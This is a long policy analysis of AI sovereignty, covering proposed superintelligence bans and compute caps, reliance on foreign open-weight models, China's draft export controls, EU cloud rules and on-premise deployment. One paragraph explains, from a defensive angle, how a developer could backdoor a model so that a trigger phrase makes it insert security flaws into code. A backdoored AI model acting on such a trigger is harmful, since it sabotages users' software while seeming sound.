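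In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). An American law could stop American companies from training or publishing such systems, but it could do little to stop a developer in Beijing. If a published model turned out to have one of the listed traits, the government would have to decide what to do about everyone who had already downloaded it.

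### Would a limit freeze the present ranking of powers?

Countries without a leading AI company have reason to distrust a global limit. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and their inspectors could block other countries' medium-sized training runs. Treaty members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb a data centre they believed was being used to develop superintelligence.

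The cap would apply to American and Chinese companies too, but they would keep the strong models they had already trained while everyone else lost the chance to catch up. If the cap had taken effect in early 2025, Moonshot almost certainly could not have trained K3. The cap would even rule out some models far behind the frontier. The largest version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the cap. The coalition could grant exemptions, but Switzerland would need American and Chinese consent to build a successor of the same size.

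*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the related argument that, without other ways to govern AI, restrictions on open models push people towards less visible tools and make poorer countries more dependent on infrastructure that a few others control.

Supporters of a limit reply that an unrestricted race also favours the leaders, probably more than a limit would. Scher and colleagues warn that whoever first builds a controllable superintelligence could gain unrivalled economic and military power, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. Even without superintelligence, labs that use their best models for research could keep extending their lead. Most countries would remain behind under a limit, but the gap would stop growing.

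Which outcome is worse depends on the country. Nepal has no realistic prospect of training a frontier model, so it would lose little under a limit, which might keep it from falling further behind. France and the United Arab Emirates have more to lose, because they have the money to try to catch up but would have no veto. Open weights would make a limit easier to accept, since every country could keep and adapt K3.1 Pro. But the owners of stronger closed models would have a lasting advantage, so a fair agreement would probably need to guarantee other countries access to those models too.

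Countries may also want to be able to leave an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limit. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to build. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires a year's notice, during which a departing country must give up its large groups of chips or make them permanently unusable.

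## Whether a foreign open model gives real sovereignty

A limit on new training would leave most countries with whatever models others had already published. Many countries are already in that position without any treaty, because they build on American or Chinese open models. The supplier can't switch off a copy that a government has stored, but it can withhold the next version, change the licence, keep the training data secret, and influence which chips, software and skills people use with the model. How much power this gives the supplier depends mostly on how hard it would be for the country to stop using its models.

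### The comparison with Huawei

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argued in September 2026 that China's power in telecoms came from being "the supplier everyone must return to", and that AI models could give it the same power. China lent Huawei's customers money on terms that a Samsung executive told British lawmakers no profit-seeking company could match. In 2006, state-controlled ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalize its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded huge contracts without competition, and later had to split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

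Removing Chinese equipment from rural networks was expensive even for the United States. Congress set aside $1.9 billion, then had to find another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. American officials feared spying and a wartime kill switch, but no case of a state using a Huawei backdoor to spy has been publicly confirmed. Sharma concludes that the power came from the dependence itself.

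She accepts that the comparison fails for the model's weights, because a country can keep its copy forever. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter can still choose another supplier. She thinks the comparison holds for everything sold alongside the model, such as chips, cloud services, loans and training courses. This second claim is mostly a forecast, since she describes today's dependence on Chinese models as shallow.

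Ethiopia's remedy also shows a limit of having several suppliers. Adding a second supplier helped it negotiate, but both suppliers were Chinese, so this would not have protected it from a decision by the Chinese government. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are likewise competitors under that government.

### What the supplier can still influence

Licence terms affect governments that want to do more than run a model for their own staff. For example, a large state telecoms company that wanted to sell hospitals and businesses access to Kimi K3 would first need an agreement with Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer, even if the government owned the machines and employed the engineers.

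*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model's training data is secret, an organization can't check whether the developer had the right to use the data or whether it contains private information. If some of the data turns out to be unacceptable, the organization can't remove it and retrain the model, so it can only try to correct the model's behaviour.

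The model could also contain a backdoor. For example, a developer could train it to write sound code until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and then to add a security flaw. Running the model offline would stop it from sending secrets abroad but would not prevent this. Lin and colleagues warn that retraining a model until it passes a set of tests doesn't prove that no backdoor remains. Limiting which systems the model can reach is a partial remedy, though a tightly contained model can do less. Woodward and Rogoyski note that any organization can do this on its own infrastructure without owning a frontier model.

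Software could tie models to particular chips. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. According to Sharma, eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it came out in spring 2026. If future models run well only on Huawei's chips, a government that wants to change models may have to replace its chips too. For now the tie is weak, because moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days.

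Huawei has also promised training courses for 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Sharma. American companies run similar programmes. Someone who can fine-tune one company's open model can probably learn to fine-tune another's fairly quickly, so these courses are more likely to tie a country to a cloud or a type of chip than to a family of models.

### China's draft export controls

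A government that relies on a foreign open model has the least control over the next release. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it wouldn't affect the copies of K3 that other countries have.

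New open releases would also be easy to license under the draft. The commerce ministry promised reporters that open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, which it expects to approve almost as soon as a company files. Installing a restricted model on machines abroad would count as an export, though a company could get an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud. Selling access over the internet would not count as an export, so a ministry in another country could rent a restricted closed model from China without any export licence. But the supplier would need a licence to install the model on the ministry's own machines, which is what a government seeking sovereignty would usually want.

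The draft is stricter on cyberattack tools. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. GLM-5.3 can do both, but its weights were already public, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes. A more capable successor might be a harder case, because an automatic licence presumably can't cover a banned technology. The ministries would have to decide whether a general model that can write effective malicious code counts as a cyberattack tool.

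Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Within a week of the announcement, the account said that both companies had registered and were allowed to release models openly and license them overseas. The account also said the rules would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, so the interim rules have not stopped the supply of strong models.

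They do give Beijing a way to stop it. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that China is making clear it can cut off its models, though it isn't doing so now. The commerce ministry says it will keep adjusting the list and will remove technology that is no longer advanced, but it could tighten the list by the same procedure. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization when they work together on building AI capacity. Access to restricted technology could therefore come to depend partly on a country's relations with China.

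If Chinese releases stopped, a government would keep its stored copy of K3.1 Pro, but the copy would fall further behind the frontier every month. The government could switch to an American open model such as Amazon's Ergo, which was about six months behind the frontier when it was released, but the government would then depend on Washington continuing to allow such releases.

### Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea

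Countries describe Chinese open models as "something you can control", a phrase Sharma attributes to Malaysia. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a "sovereign" AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. The previous week, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules.

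Sharma uses the episode to show how Chinese suppliers bundle a free model with their own hardware, but admits that it also showed American power over a sovereign government. It is better evidence of American power, because China withheld nothing from Malaysia, while the United States objected to the Chinese chips and got its way. Malaysia could still have downloaded DeepSeek's weights and run them on Nvidia's chips, but it would then have relied on an American supplier for the hardware.

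Singapore has spread its risk across suppliers. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first models in its SEA-LION family from scratch for Southeast Asian languages. It built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 added one based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma calls this mix of American and Chinese base models a sophisticated hedge. The hedge is valuable mainly because AI Singapore has already moved its own data and tests from one base model to another and knows how much work this takes. The later versions still depend on other developers publishing good base models.

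South Korea set a stricter standard. In August 2025, its science ministry chose five teams to compete in building a national model, with public support for computing. The ministry let them borrow ideas and designs from published research, but expected them to start with untrained weights. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, whose model included a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder converts images into numbers the language model can use. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and had chosen a standard one for compatibility.

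The head of a rival start-up accused another contestant, Upstage, of deriving its model from one by Z.ai, because the two models had similar weights. Upstage settled the matter by presenting its training records in public, and its accuser apologized. The case gives developers a practical reason to keep full records of how they made a model.

The Korean rule measures where a model's parts came from, which is only a rough guide to dependence. Naver could have kept using the encoder forever, and replacing it would have been far easier than replacing the whole model. But if foreign releases stop, a team that has trained a large model from untrained weights can do it again, while a team that has only adapted other people's models may not know how.

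### Thomson and Project Greenhouse

Two technical reports from 2026 disagree about whether a country or company needs that ability. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thomson* that continued training of an open model gives most organizations enough control. They work mainly at the information company Thomson Reuters, and started from two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the larger of which has 397 billion parameters. A team of at most three dozen people did the work in three months, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. The final training run of the larger model cost under $450,000, while the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for reusable research and tools.

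The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5 on 24 tests, compared with 73.0 for its Qwen base and 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of long legal assignments, it scored 85.7, while the base scored 70.6. Chen and colleagues say the gains equal up to seven months of progress by the leading companies.

The average makes Thomson look somewhat better than it is. Thirteen of the 24 tests are in law, tax and journalism, the fields it was built for. About a third of the gain over Qwen comes from a single test of political neutrality, and without that test Thomson and Kimi K3 are almost exactly level. Thomson's scores also fell from 43.9 to 39.9 in coding, where K3 scored 66.8, and from 66.7 to 60.3 in robustness. A ministry of justice might accept weaker coding and robustness in return for the gains elsewhere, but a cyber defence agency probably wouldn't.

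Experts compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic without knowing which was which, and preferred Thomson overall across more than 3,000 conversations. Thomson could use licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the others had the open web, so the result is weak evidence about the models themselves. But it suggests that an organization with valuable private data can build a better service for its own purposes than the leading labs sell.

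Chen and colleagues treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. They accept that they had no control over the original training data of Alibaba's Qwen and that they still depend on foreign chips. But they can start each new model from their own previous one, and they argue that after a few rounds it will hardly matter that the first came from Alibaba. They also think that large-scale pre-training no longer brings big improvements. American labs planning models of about 10 trillion parameters presumably disagree. If the labs are right, models built by repeatedly training an old base will fall further and further behind.

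Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, think reliance on other people's weights can lead to a "dead end". If releases stop, an organization can keep fine-tuning the last model it has but can't rebuild it with different data or a different design. They want models that are "fully open and sovereign", meaning that anyone can reproduce the weights from public data and code, with no proprietary step.

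Their first model, Gaggle, is a reranker with about three billion parameters. Its only job is to sort a list of search results so that the most relevant come first. The researchers pre-trained it from scratch on 287 billion tokens of public text, using one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. This took roughly 1,600 chip-hours, or just over eight days. They then fine-tuned it on public examples of searches and relevant documents.

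The tests used a standard score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list. A document in third place counts half as much as it would in first. Over five years of a search competition, Gaggle averaged 0.641. Ordinary keyword search scored 0.393, and the two rerankers that Alibaba built on its own Qwen models scored 0.615 and 0.605. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a far more expensive kind of model to develop, scored 0.653. On seven other collections, Gaggle scored 0.547 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.572.

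Gaggle shows that a small team can do without foreign weights for a narrow task. It doesn't show that a small team could do so for a general model, and Lin and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to compete with industry labs in every area. They expect their early search systems to combine their own components with a proprietary frontier model. The K2 Team's fully open K2-Horizon is a general model that others can rebuild, but it is weaker than K3, and few countries have the computing power to repeat its training.

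For most governments, continued training is therefore the better way to get a capable model now. Greenhouse's approach makes more sense for components that handle sensitive material and for training people who could build a larger model if they had to.

### A test for governments

A government can measure its dependence by practising a switch to another model. It would adapt a base model from a different country, using the same data and tests it used for its current model, and record the time, the cost and any loss of quality. Thomson's three months is a reasonable target for a team that already has its tools. The exercise works only if the government owns the data and tests, because a contractor that keeps them becomes another supplier it can't easily leave. Repeating the exercise every year or so would show whether switching was becoming more expensive, which is the warning sign in Sharma's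 argument.

The government should also work out how long it could manage if releases stopped. Its staff would have to repair the software that runs the model, replace broken chips and carry out further training without outside help. For translating letters, a stored model might be good enough for many years. For a task where rivals keep improving, its useful life is roughly

(m − g) / r

where g is how far the model is behind the frontier now, m is the largest gap the task can tolerate and r is how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose a cyber defence agency can tolerate a gap of 15 points on Epoch AI's index. If its model is seven points behind and the frontier gains 1.2 points a month, the agency has (15 − 7) / 1.2, or a little under seven months. It is safe if it can switch to another supplier's newer model in three months, but not if the switch takes nine.

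AI Singapore would probably do well on the first part of this test, since it has already built SEA-LION on several base models. The surviving Korean teams are better prepared if nobody publishes new base models.

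## European strategies built on open models

The European Union is rich enough to train its own models as well as adapt foreign ones, but Europeans disagree about how much to spend on each. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes two proposed laws (the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act), an Open Source Strategy, and a plan for using AI in the energy sector. Nine days later the US government cut off Claude Fable 5. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* points out that this drew more attention to Europe's dependence than any policy paper could have.

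The package mainly responds to Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three foreign companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to move the most sensitive government work to clouds that no foreign government can search or switch off.

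### What the proposals would require

The Open Source Strategy is a policy paper and binds nobody outside the Commission. The Cloud and AI Development Act would apply directly in every member state, but the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve it first, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 August, and Pinsent Masons, another law firm, warned that the process could be long. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to pass, so the act was almost certainly still a draft in December.

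The best-known part of the Cloud and AI Development Act is a four-level scale for cloud services. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* calls the scale the most contested element and traces it to a French scheme, SecNumCloud.

| Level | How a cloud provider would qualify | Which public bodies would need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assesses itself, and stores and processes data on EU infrastructure | All of them, as a minimum |
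| 2 | Passes an independent audit, with a yearly review | Bodies whose work affects public order, if a national risk assessment finds this level sufficient |
| 3 | Passes a stricter audit; foreign-controlled providers need the Commission to approve their home country | Public-order bodies facing greater risks |
| 4 | Passes the strictest audit, with no route for approved countries | The most critical activities, such as defence |

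The description of level 1 comes from Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026). "Public order" covers defence, policing, justice and border control, and essential sectors such as energy and health. Governments would have a year after the act entered into force to finish their risk assessments, then up to 12 months to move to a suitable cloud. A ministry might therefore be able to keep its present supplier for up to two years.

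The levels rate the company that hosts an AI system, and the draft expressly excludes the model itself. In principle, a defence ministry could run a closed American model on a level 4 cloud and still lose access to it overnight, because an order like the one in June binds the model's owner wherever the servers are. If the ministry ran Kimi K3 on the same cloud, no foreign order could stop it. A government needs both sovereign hosting and open weights because they protect against different kinds of withdrawal, but the draft makes only sovereign hosting compulsory.

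The draft asks governments to "encourage" public bodies to use open-source components, taking security, cost and other criteria into account. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) is more ambitious. It promises support for open-source AI models and for the software that runs on Europe's public AI supercomputers, guidelines to help open-source products compete for government contracts, and a fund to maintain essential open-source components. The Commission estimates that this would take €2 billion of public and private money over seven years, or about €290 million a year. That annual amount is about 0.1% of the €264 billion the EU spends on IT each year, mostly on proprietary American products.

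The strategy does not make clear which models count as open. Its definition of open-source software excludes licences that discriminate against any group of users, so K3's, which sets special terms for large hosts, would not qualify. But the strategy praises the French company Mistral for its open-weight models, although Mistral does not publish its training data.

In its strategy, the Commission wants to keep European copies of critical source code and software packages, so that users still have them if a foreign website closes. It doesn't mention model weights. Adding them would be cheap, since K3 fits on one hard drive, and would give every member state the stored fallback that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

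### How much room American providers would keep

*EU's cloud sovereignty push leaves room for US hyperscalers* (2026) reports analysts' view that any shift to European clouds will be gradual, because American companies could keep supplying much of the market. The draft supports this view. Foreign-controlled providers need their country's approval only at level 3, which suggests they can qualify for lower levels without it, and the Commission expects that most public services will not need the highest levels. A public body could also ignore the levels if no suitable service existed, a similar tender had failed in the past year, or compliance would cost too much. Private companies would mostly be free to choose.

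Buyers of innovative cloud and AI systems would have to give bidders credit for using European technology, including European models. But the Commission suggests awarding at most 15 of 120 points for this, so a European bidder could overcome a 14-point deficit on quality and price, but not a 20-point one.

Free-software groups have a related complaint. April's *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026) says the Commission diagnosed the problem fairly well but refused to give free software legal priority in the public sector. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) is more hopeful, but argues that success depends on binding rules and long-term funding.

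The Commission replies that protection should match the risk. A town's parking permits don't need the same cloud as its country's police files, and stricter hosting would cost more. The EU has also promised foreign companies access to public contracts under World Trade Organization rules, except where protecting public order requires otherwise. The Commission states in the draft that "sovereign" products from American companies leave the core problem unsolved, because the provider is still subject to foreign law.

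At level 3, the Commission can approve a country only if that country has no power to make a provider interrupt its service and no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The US government used such a power in June. If the Commission applies these criteria, it can't approve the United States while the US government keeps these powers, and American companies will be excluded from level 3. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which the Commission consulted on its plans, look like better candidates.

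The Commission's case is weaker at the lower levels. Governments would judge the risk mainly one activity at a time, and losing one parking system is a nuisance. But if thousands of such systems ran on the same three American clouds, one order could stop them all at once and cause a national emergency. The draft asks governments to consider using several providers but doesn't oblige them to.

### Three ways to supply a European model

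European clouds still need AI models to host, and Europe has tried three ways of producing them. OpenEuroLLM is a research consortium of 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres, coordinated from Charles University in Prague. Apertus is a national public model that two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Mistral is a private company in Paris.

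| | OpenEuroLLM | Apertus | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €37.4 million over three years from February 2025, including €20.6 million from the EU | Public funding, and about 6 million chip-hours on a national supercomputer for the larger model | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 alone |
| Size | A planned family of models | 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | 675 billion parameters (Mistral Large 3, December 2025) |
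| Languages | All 24 official EU languages and several others | More than 1,000 in the training data | Dozens |
| Openness | Fully open, by design | Fully open | Open weights for some models; others closed |

Apertus is the easiest to judge because its developers published everything. On six tests of general language ability, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5 before post-training. Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 67.3 and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5 scored 69.8, but both were already about a year old when Apertus came out. Apertus showed that a small country's public institutions could reach the level of year-old open models with legally cautious, fully documented data. By late 2026 the best open models were two years newer than Llama 3.1, and K3 has 40 times as many parameters as Apertus. Apertus is still good enough for jobs like the confidential translation in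 Ticino, but it can't replace K3.1 Pro for hard programming or cyber defence.

OpenEuroLLM has even less chance of matching the leaders. Its whole budget is a small fraction of the cost of one frontier training run, and it has to split the money among 20 partners and serve dozens of languages. For a similar sum, Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen and came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on the tests it chose. If the EU had only wanted the most capable model for €37 million, it would have done better to copy Thomson Reuters. OpenEuroLLM's advantages are that anyone could rebuild its models with different data and that its researchers learn to train a model without starting from a foreign one.

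Mistral comes closest to the leading open developers. On LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers, Mistral Large 3 ranked second at its release among open models that don't reason step by step before answering. Several open reasoning models ranked higher. At the pace Epoch AI measures on its index, even a model that matched the best closed model in December 2025 would now be about 14 points behind the best closed model, twice the gap for the best open models. Mistral Large 3 has a quarter as many parameters as Moonshot's K3, and Mistral would need a much stronger model to catch up.

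Mistral is privately funded and controlled. Its largest investor in 2025 was the Dutch company ASML, which put in €1.3 billion, but American funds and Nvidia also own shares. Mistral decides which weights to publish and has kept some of its models closed. For a French ministry, a closed Mistral model is safer than a closed American one because Washington has less power over a company in Paris. But the ministry would still depend on Mistral's prices and survival, which it could avoid by using Apertus.

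### A European frontier model or wider use of AI

In June the Commission wanted Europe to work on frontier AI. Its draft act calls frontier AI technologies "critical strategic assets" and would give priority projects time on Europe's public supercomputers. To qualify, a project would need at least three member states to pool computing time. The EU would add at least as much if it had capacity. The criteria don't require a project to publish its model's weights, so European taxpayers could pay for a closed model.

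In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe need not build frontier technology to gain most from it. This was more a change of emphasis than a reversal, because frontier AI was only one of eight objectives in the June draft, and several others concerned getting companies and public services to use AI. Her remark doesn't alter the draft, but it matters for the budget because frontier training is by far the most expensive of the eight and would be hard to sustain without high-level political support.

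The best evidence for her view is that Europeans use little of the AI already available to them. Eurostat found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The EU's target is for 75% of companies to use AI, cloud services or big data by 2030. A company that uses no AI gains far more from adopting a year-old model, which can be a cheap open one, than from an improvement in the most advanced models.

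The other argument for adopting open models is financial. A frontier lab has to pay for a bigger training run every year, and Europe has too few investors willing to take that risk. According to the Commission, the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China.

Supporters of a European frontier model can cite June, when Fable disappeared and the businesses that had adopted it enthusiastically lost the most. Adoption without a supply of models therefore increases dependence. Open models solve this problem only while someone else keeps releasing them, and China's October proposals would give Beijing a way to stop Chinese releases. Being a year behind an attacker could be disastrous in cyber defence, where the draft act singles out a need for frontier projects.

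They can also point to Moonshot, which got close to the frontier with much less computing power than its American rivals. Europe plans to build AI "gigafactories", each with the equivalent of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. Training Apertus took roughly 6 million chip-hours, so one such site could repeat it in a little over three days. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, the chips for each site would cost $2–4 billion, which the EU could afford. Each site would still be much smaller than Colossus 2, and as of June the EU had not yet opened the call for tenders.

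The two sides are partly arguing about different purposes. For most offices and factories, von der Leyen is right, and the money would do more good in training staff and reorganizing work. But if Europe only adopts models, it will gradually lose the people who know how to train large ones. It could keep those skills for less money by deliberately staying about a year behind the frontier. At the rate of improvement that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, matching last year's best models takes roughly a third of the original computing. The resulting model might be worse than a free Chinese one, and politicians would still have to defend paying for it. But Europe would have a team that could continue developing models if free ones were no longer released.

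### Paying for safety as well

The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel work, argues that open models bring sovereignty only if governments invest in safety at the same time. One practical reason is that a ministry running its own copy of a model has to watch for misuse and repair faulty safeguards itself. Fine-tuning can also weaken those safeguards by accident. Without people who can test the model, the ministry nominally controls a system it doesn't understand.

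The other reason is political. Petropoulos and colleagues fear that a major misuse could end the release of open models. If that happened after Europe had built its public services on these models, it would lose its source of new ones when it depended on them most.

The AI Act already gives Europe some of the law it needs by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. The Open Source Strategy adds little. It calls for open models with "appropriate safeguards" but doesn't specify any, and its security measures deal mainly with flaws in ordinary software. Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3's hacking ability within days of the model's announcement. If the EU wants to rely on models like K3, it needs to be able to do the same before ministries install them.

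## Running open models on government and company premises

On-premise deployment means running a model on machines that the organization using it controls. A ministry that does this decides who sees its data and when the model changes, but it has to do the testing, repairs and monitoring that a closed provider would do.

### From download to daily use

The Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron runs GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, for programming. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), who work there, describe the system in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*. They chose GLM-5.2 because it led the open models on a coding test, has a permissive licence, and comes in a compressed version that fits on four Nvidia B200 chips instead of eight or more.

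Before installing a model, staff should check that the download is authentic. They can compute a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the one the developer published. This reveals whether a file was altered after publication, but not whether the developer put in a backdoor. Who compressed the model also matters. Pegatron first ran a version that other users had compressed and later switched to one compressed by Nvidia. Engineers then load the weights with a serving program such as vLLM, which takes requests over the internal network.

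A newly installed model has no access to the institution's files. The usual way to connect them is retrieval-augmented generation, which the US Air Force used in its chatbot NIPRGPT, according to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025). Software splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The software must first check which files the user may open, so that a junior clerk can't ask about a colleague's disciplinary record and get an answer.

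Access controls matter even within one company, because a shared server holds several departments' text in memory at once. Pegatron gives each developer a personal access token, encrypts traffic and separates users' network connections. The institution should also log who used which version of the model and when, so it can investigate a leak or a bad decision. If the logs include prompts, they need as much protection as the documents.

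Staff should test the model on a fixed set of their own tasks before launch and before every update. They should also keep the old version in case the new one does worse.

### Who can read the data or stop the service

The protection an open model gives depends on where it runs.

| Where the model runs | Who could read the data | Who could stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| A disconnected network, with no link to the outside | Authorized staff, or anyone who gets physical access | The institution |
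| The institution's own data centre | Its administrators, contractors with remote access, or hackers | The institution, or hackers |
| A domestic cloud | The same people, plus the cloud company and domestic authorities with a legal order | The cloud company or the domestic government |
| A foreign company's cloud on home soil | The same people, plus possibly the company's home government | The cloud company, the domestic government or the company's home government |

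Encryption protects stored files from a cloud company, but the chips normally have to process the text unencrypted. Some newer chips can also shield the text during processing. An institution that loses its cloud can move an open-weight model to another one, provided it has kept copies of the weights and its documents. If it rents a closed model, the model's owner can also stop the service.

### Deployments with published results

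The French state gave 10,000 officials an AI assistant between December 2025 and June 2026. The agreement published by its digital directorate (DINUM, 2025) specifies Mistral's closed models on dedicated machines, provided with the French cloud company Outscale. The trial therefore tested a domestic cloud rather than open weights, but the state measured the results unusually carefully.

*Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), an evaluation by DITP, the directorate for public-sector reform, reports that 75% of survey respondents found the assistant useful for their job. The assistant led 56% to use tools such as ChatGPT less at work, although 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better. The evaluators also timed 33 volunteers, who did one task with the assistant and another without it. With the assistant, the average time to summarize a document fell from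 33 minutes to 28, and the average mark rose from 14.2 to 15.4 out of 20. The gains for answering emails were smaller. DITP warns against generalizing from so few people.

No separate cost has been published for the French trial, but DINUM committed €8.7 million to all its AI work between 2023 and 2025, and the ministries committed €26.2 million, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026). The government inspectors who wrote the report found that AI costs often exceeded forecasts and that ministries were building separate general-purpose assistants. The inspectors want ministries to share chips and use standard contract clauses that make it easier to leave a supplier.

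The US Air Force ran its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, but closed it on 31 December 2025 in favour of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil (*Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). According to DefenseScoop, users lost their chat histories and workspaces, and the Air Force gave them no tool to export their work. An institution that runs its own service can cut off its users just as a supplier can, so its staff need a way to take their work with them.

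Pegatron's experiment gives an idea of how using a less capable model affects programming. For four weeks in May and June 2026, Peng programmed with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 through Anthropic's paid service, then spent four weeks using GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on Pegatron's chips. Repairs made up 46% of the changes Peng saved to the code with Claude and 75% with GLM. The gap appeared in small, medium and large changes alike.

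GLM was still cheaper than Claude if Peng was charged for only 160 hours of the chips' time. Including repair time at $35 an hour, four weeks cost $5,859 with GLM and $9,774 with Claude. If Pegatron reserved the chips for Peng around the clock, GLM cost $14,051. These figures assume that each repair takes 15 minutes. The saving in the 160-hour case would disappear if repairs took about 56 minutes each, or 20 minutes for an engineer who costs $100 an hour.

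The experiment had only one participant, a developer who knew the hypothesis. The two models also ran in different coding programs, and Pegatron had compressed GLM, so the experiment compared whole systems and not just models.

Thomson Reuters runs models on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues report that the company's own serving system processed 370 billion tokens in the months after April 2026, apparently on reserved cloud machines. Self-hosting GLM-5.2 cost the company 19.7% less than buying access from outside hosts.

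### What users of r/LocalLLaMA gain

Lee and colleagues studied what individuals gain from running models themselves. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from the forum r/LocalLLaMA and used software to sort the posts into 56 topics. They chose the most discussed posts from the relevant topics, and one researcher labelled the themes in them. They describe the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

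They conclude that open models give users control over where their data goes, how the model runs and when it changes. One member complained that OpenAI's updates had repeatedly broken working prompts. Another used a local model in therapy to protect patients' privacy. A fixed version may be even more valuable to an institution, because an auditor can rerun a disputed case on the same weights.

Members disagreed about cost. One had processed 8 billion tokens for $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest paid service. Another calculated that a new laptop would have to run a small model non-stop for six years to pay for itself.

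The sample is a poor guide to institutions. Reddit's users tend to be younger and male, and at least half of the people in the sample commented only once. The posts also end in January 2025, months before the French trial and Pegatron's experiment began.

### Maintenance, monitoring and idle chips

The model-serving program, the document search software and the operating system all need security patches. Pegatron checks its software for known flaws every night. On a disconnected network, someone has to carry each patch in by hand, which makes delays more likely. Pegatron estimates that an engineer to maintain the system costs $3,125 a month, or about $30 for each of 100 developers. An office with ten users would pay ten times as much per person.

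The provider of a closed model can spot a new kind of misuse at one customer and block it for all the others. A ministry running its own model sees only its own logs, so it may not recognize an attack that has already hit other ministries. National cybersecurity agencies could help by collecting reports of such attacks, but ministries would have to share some information they had kept private.

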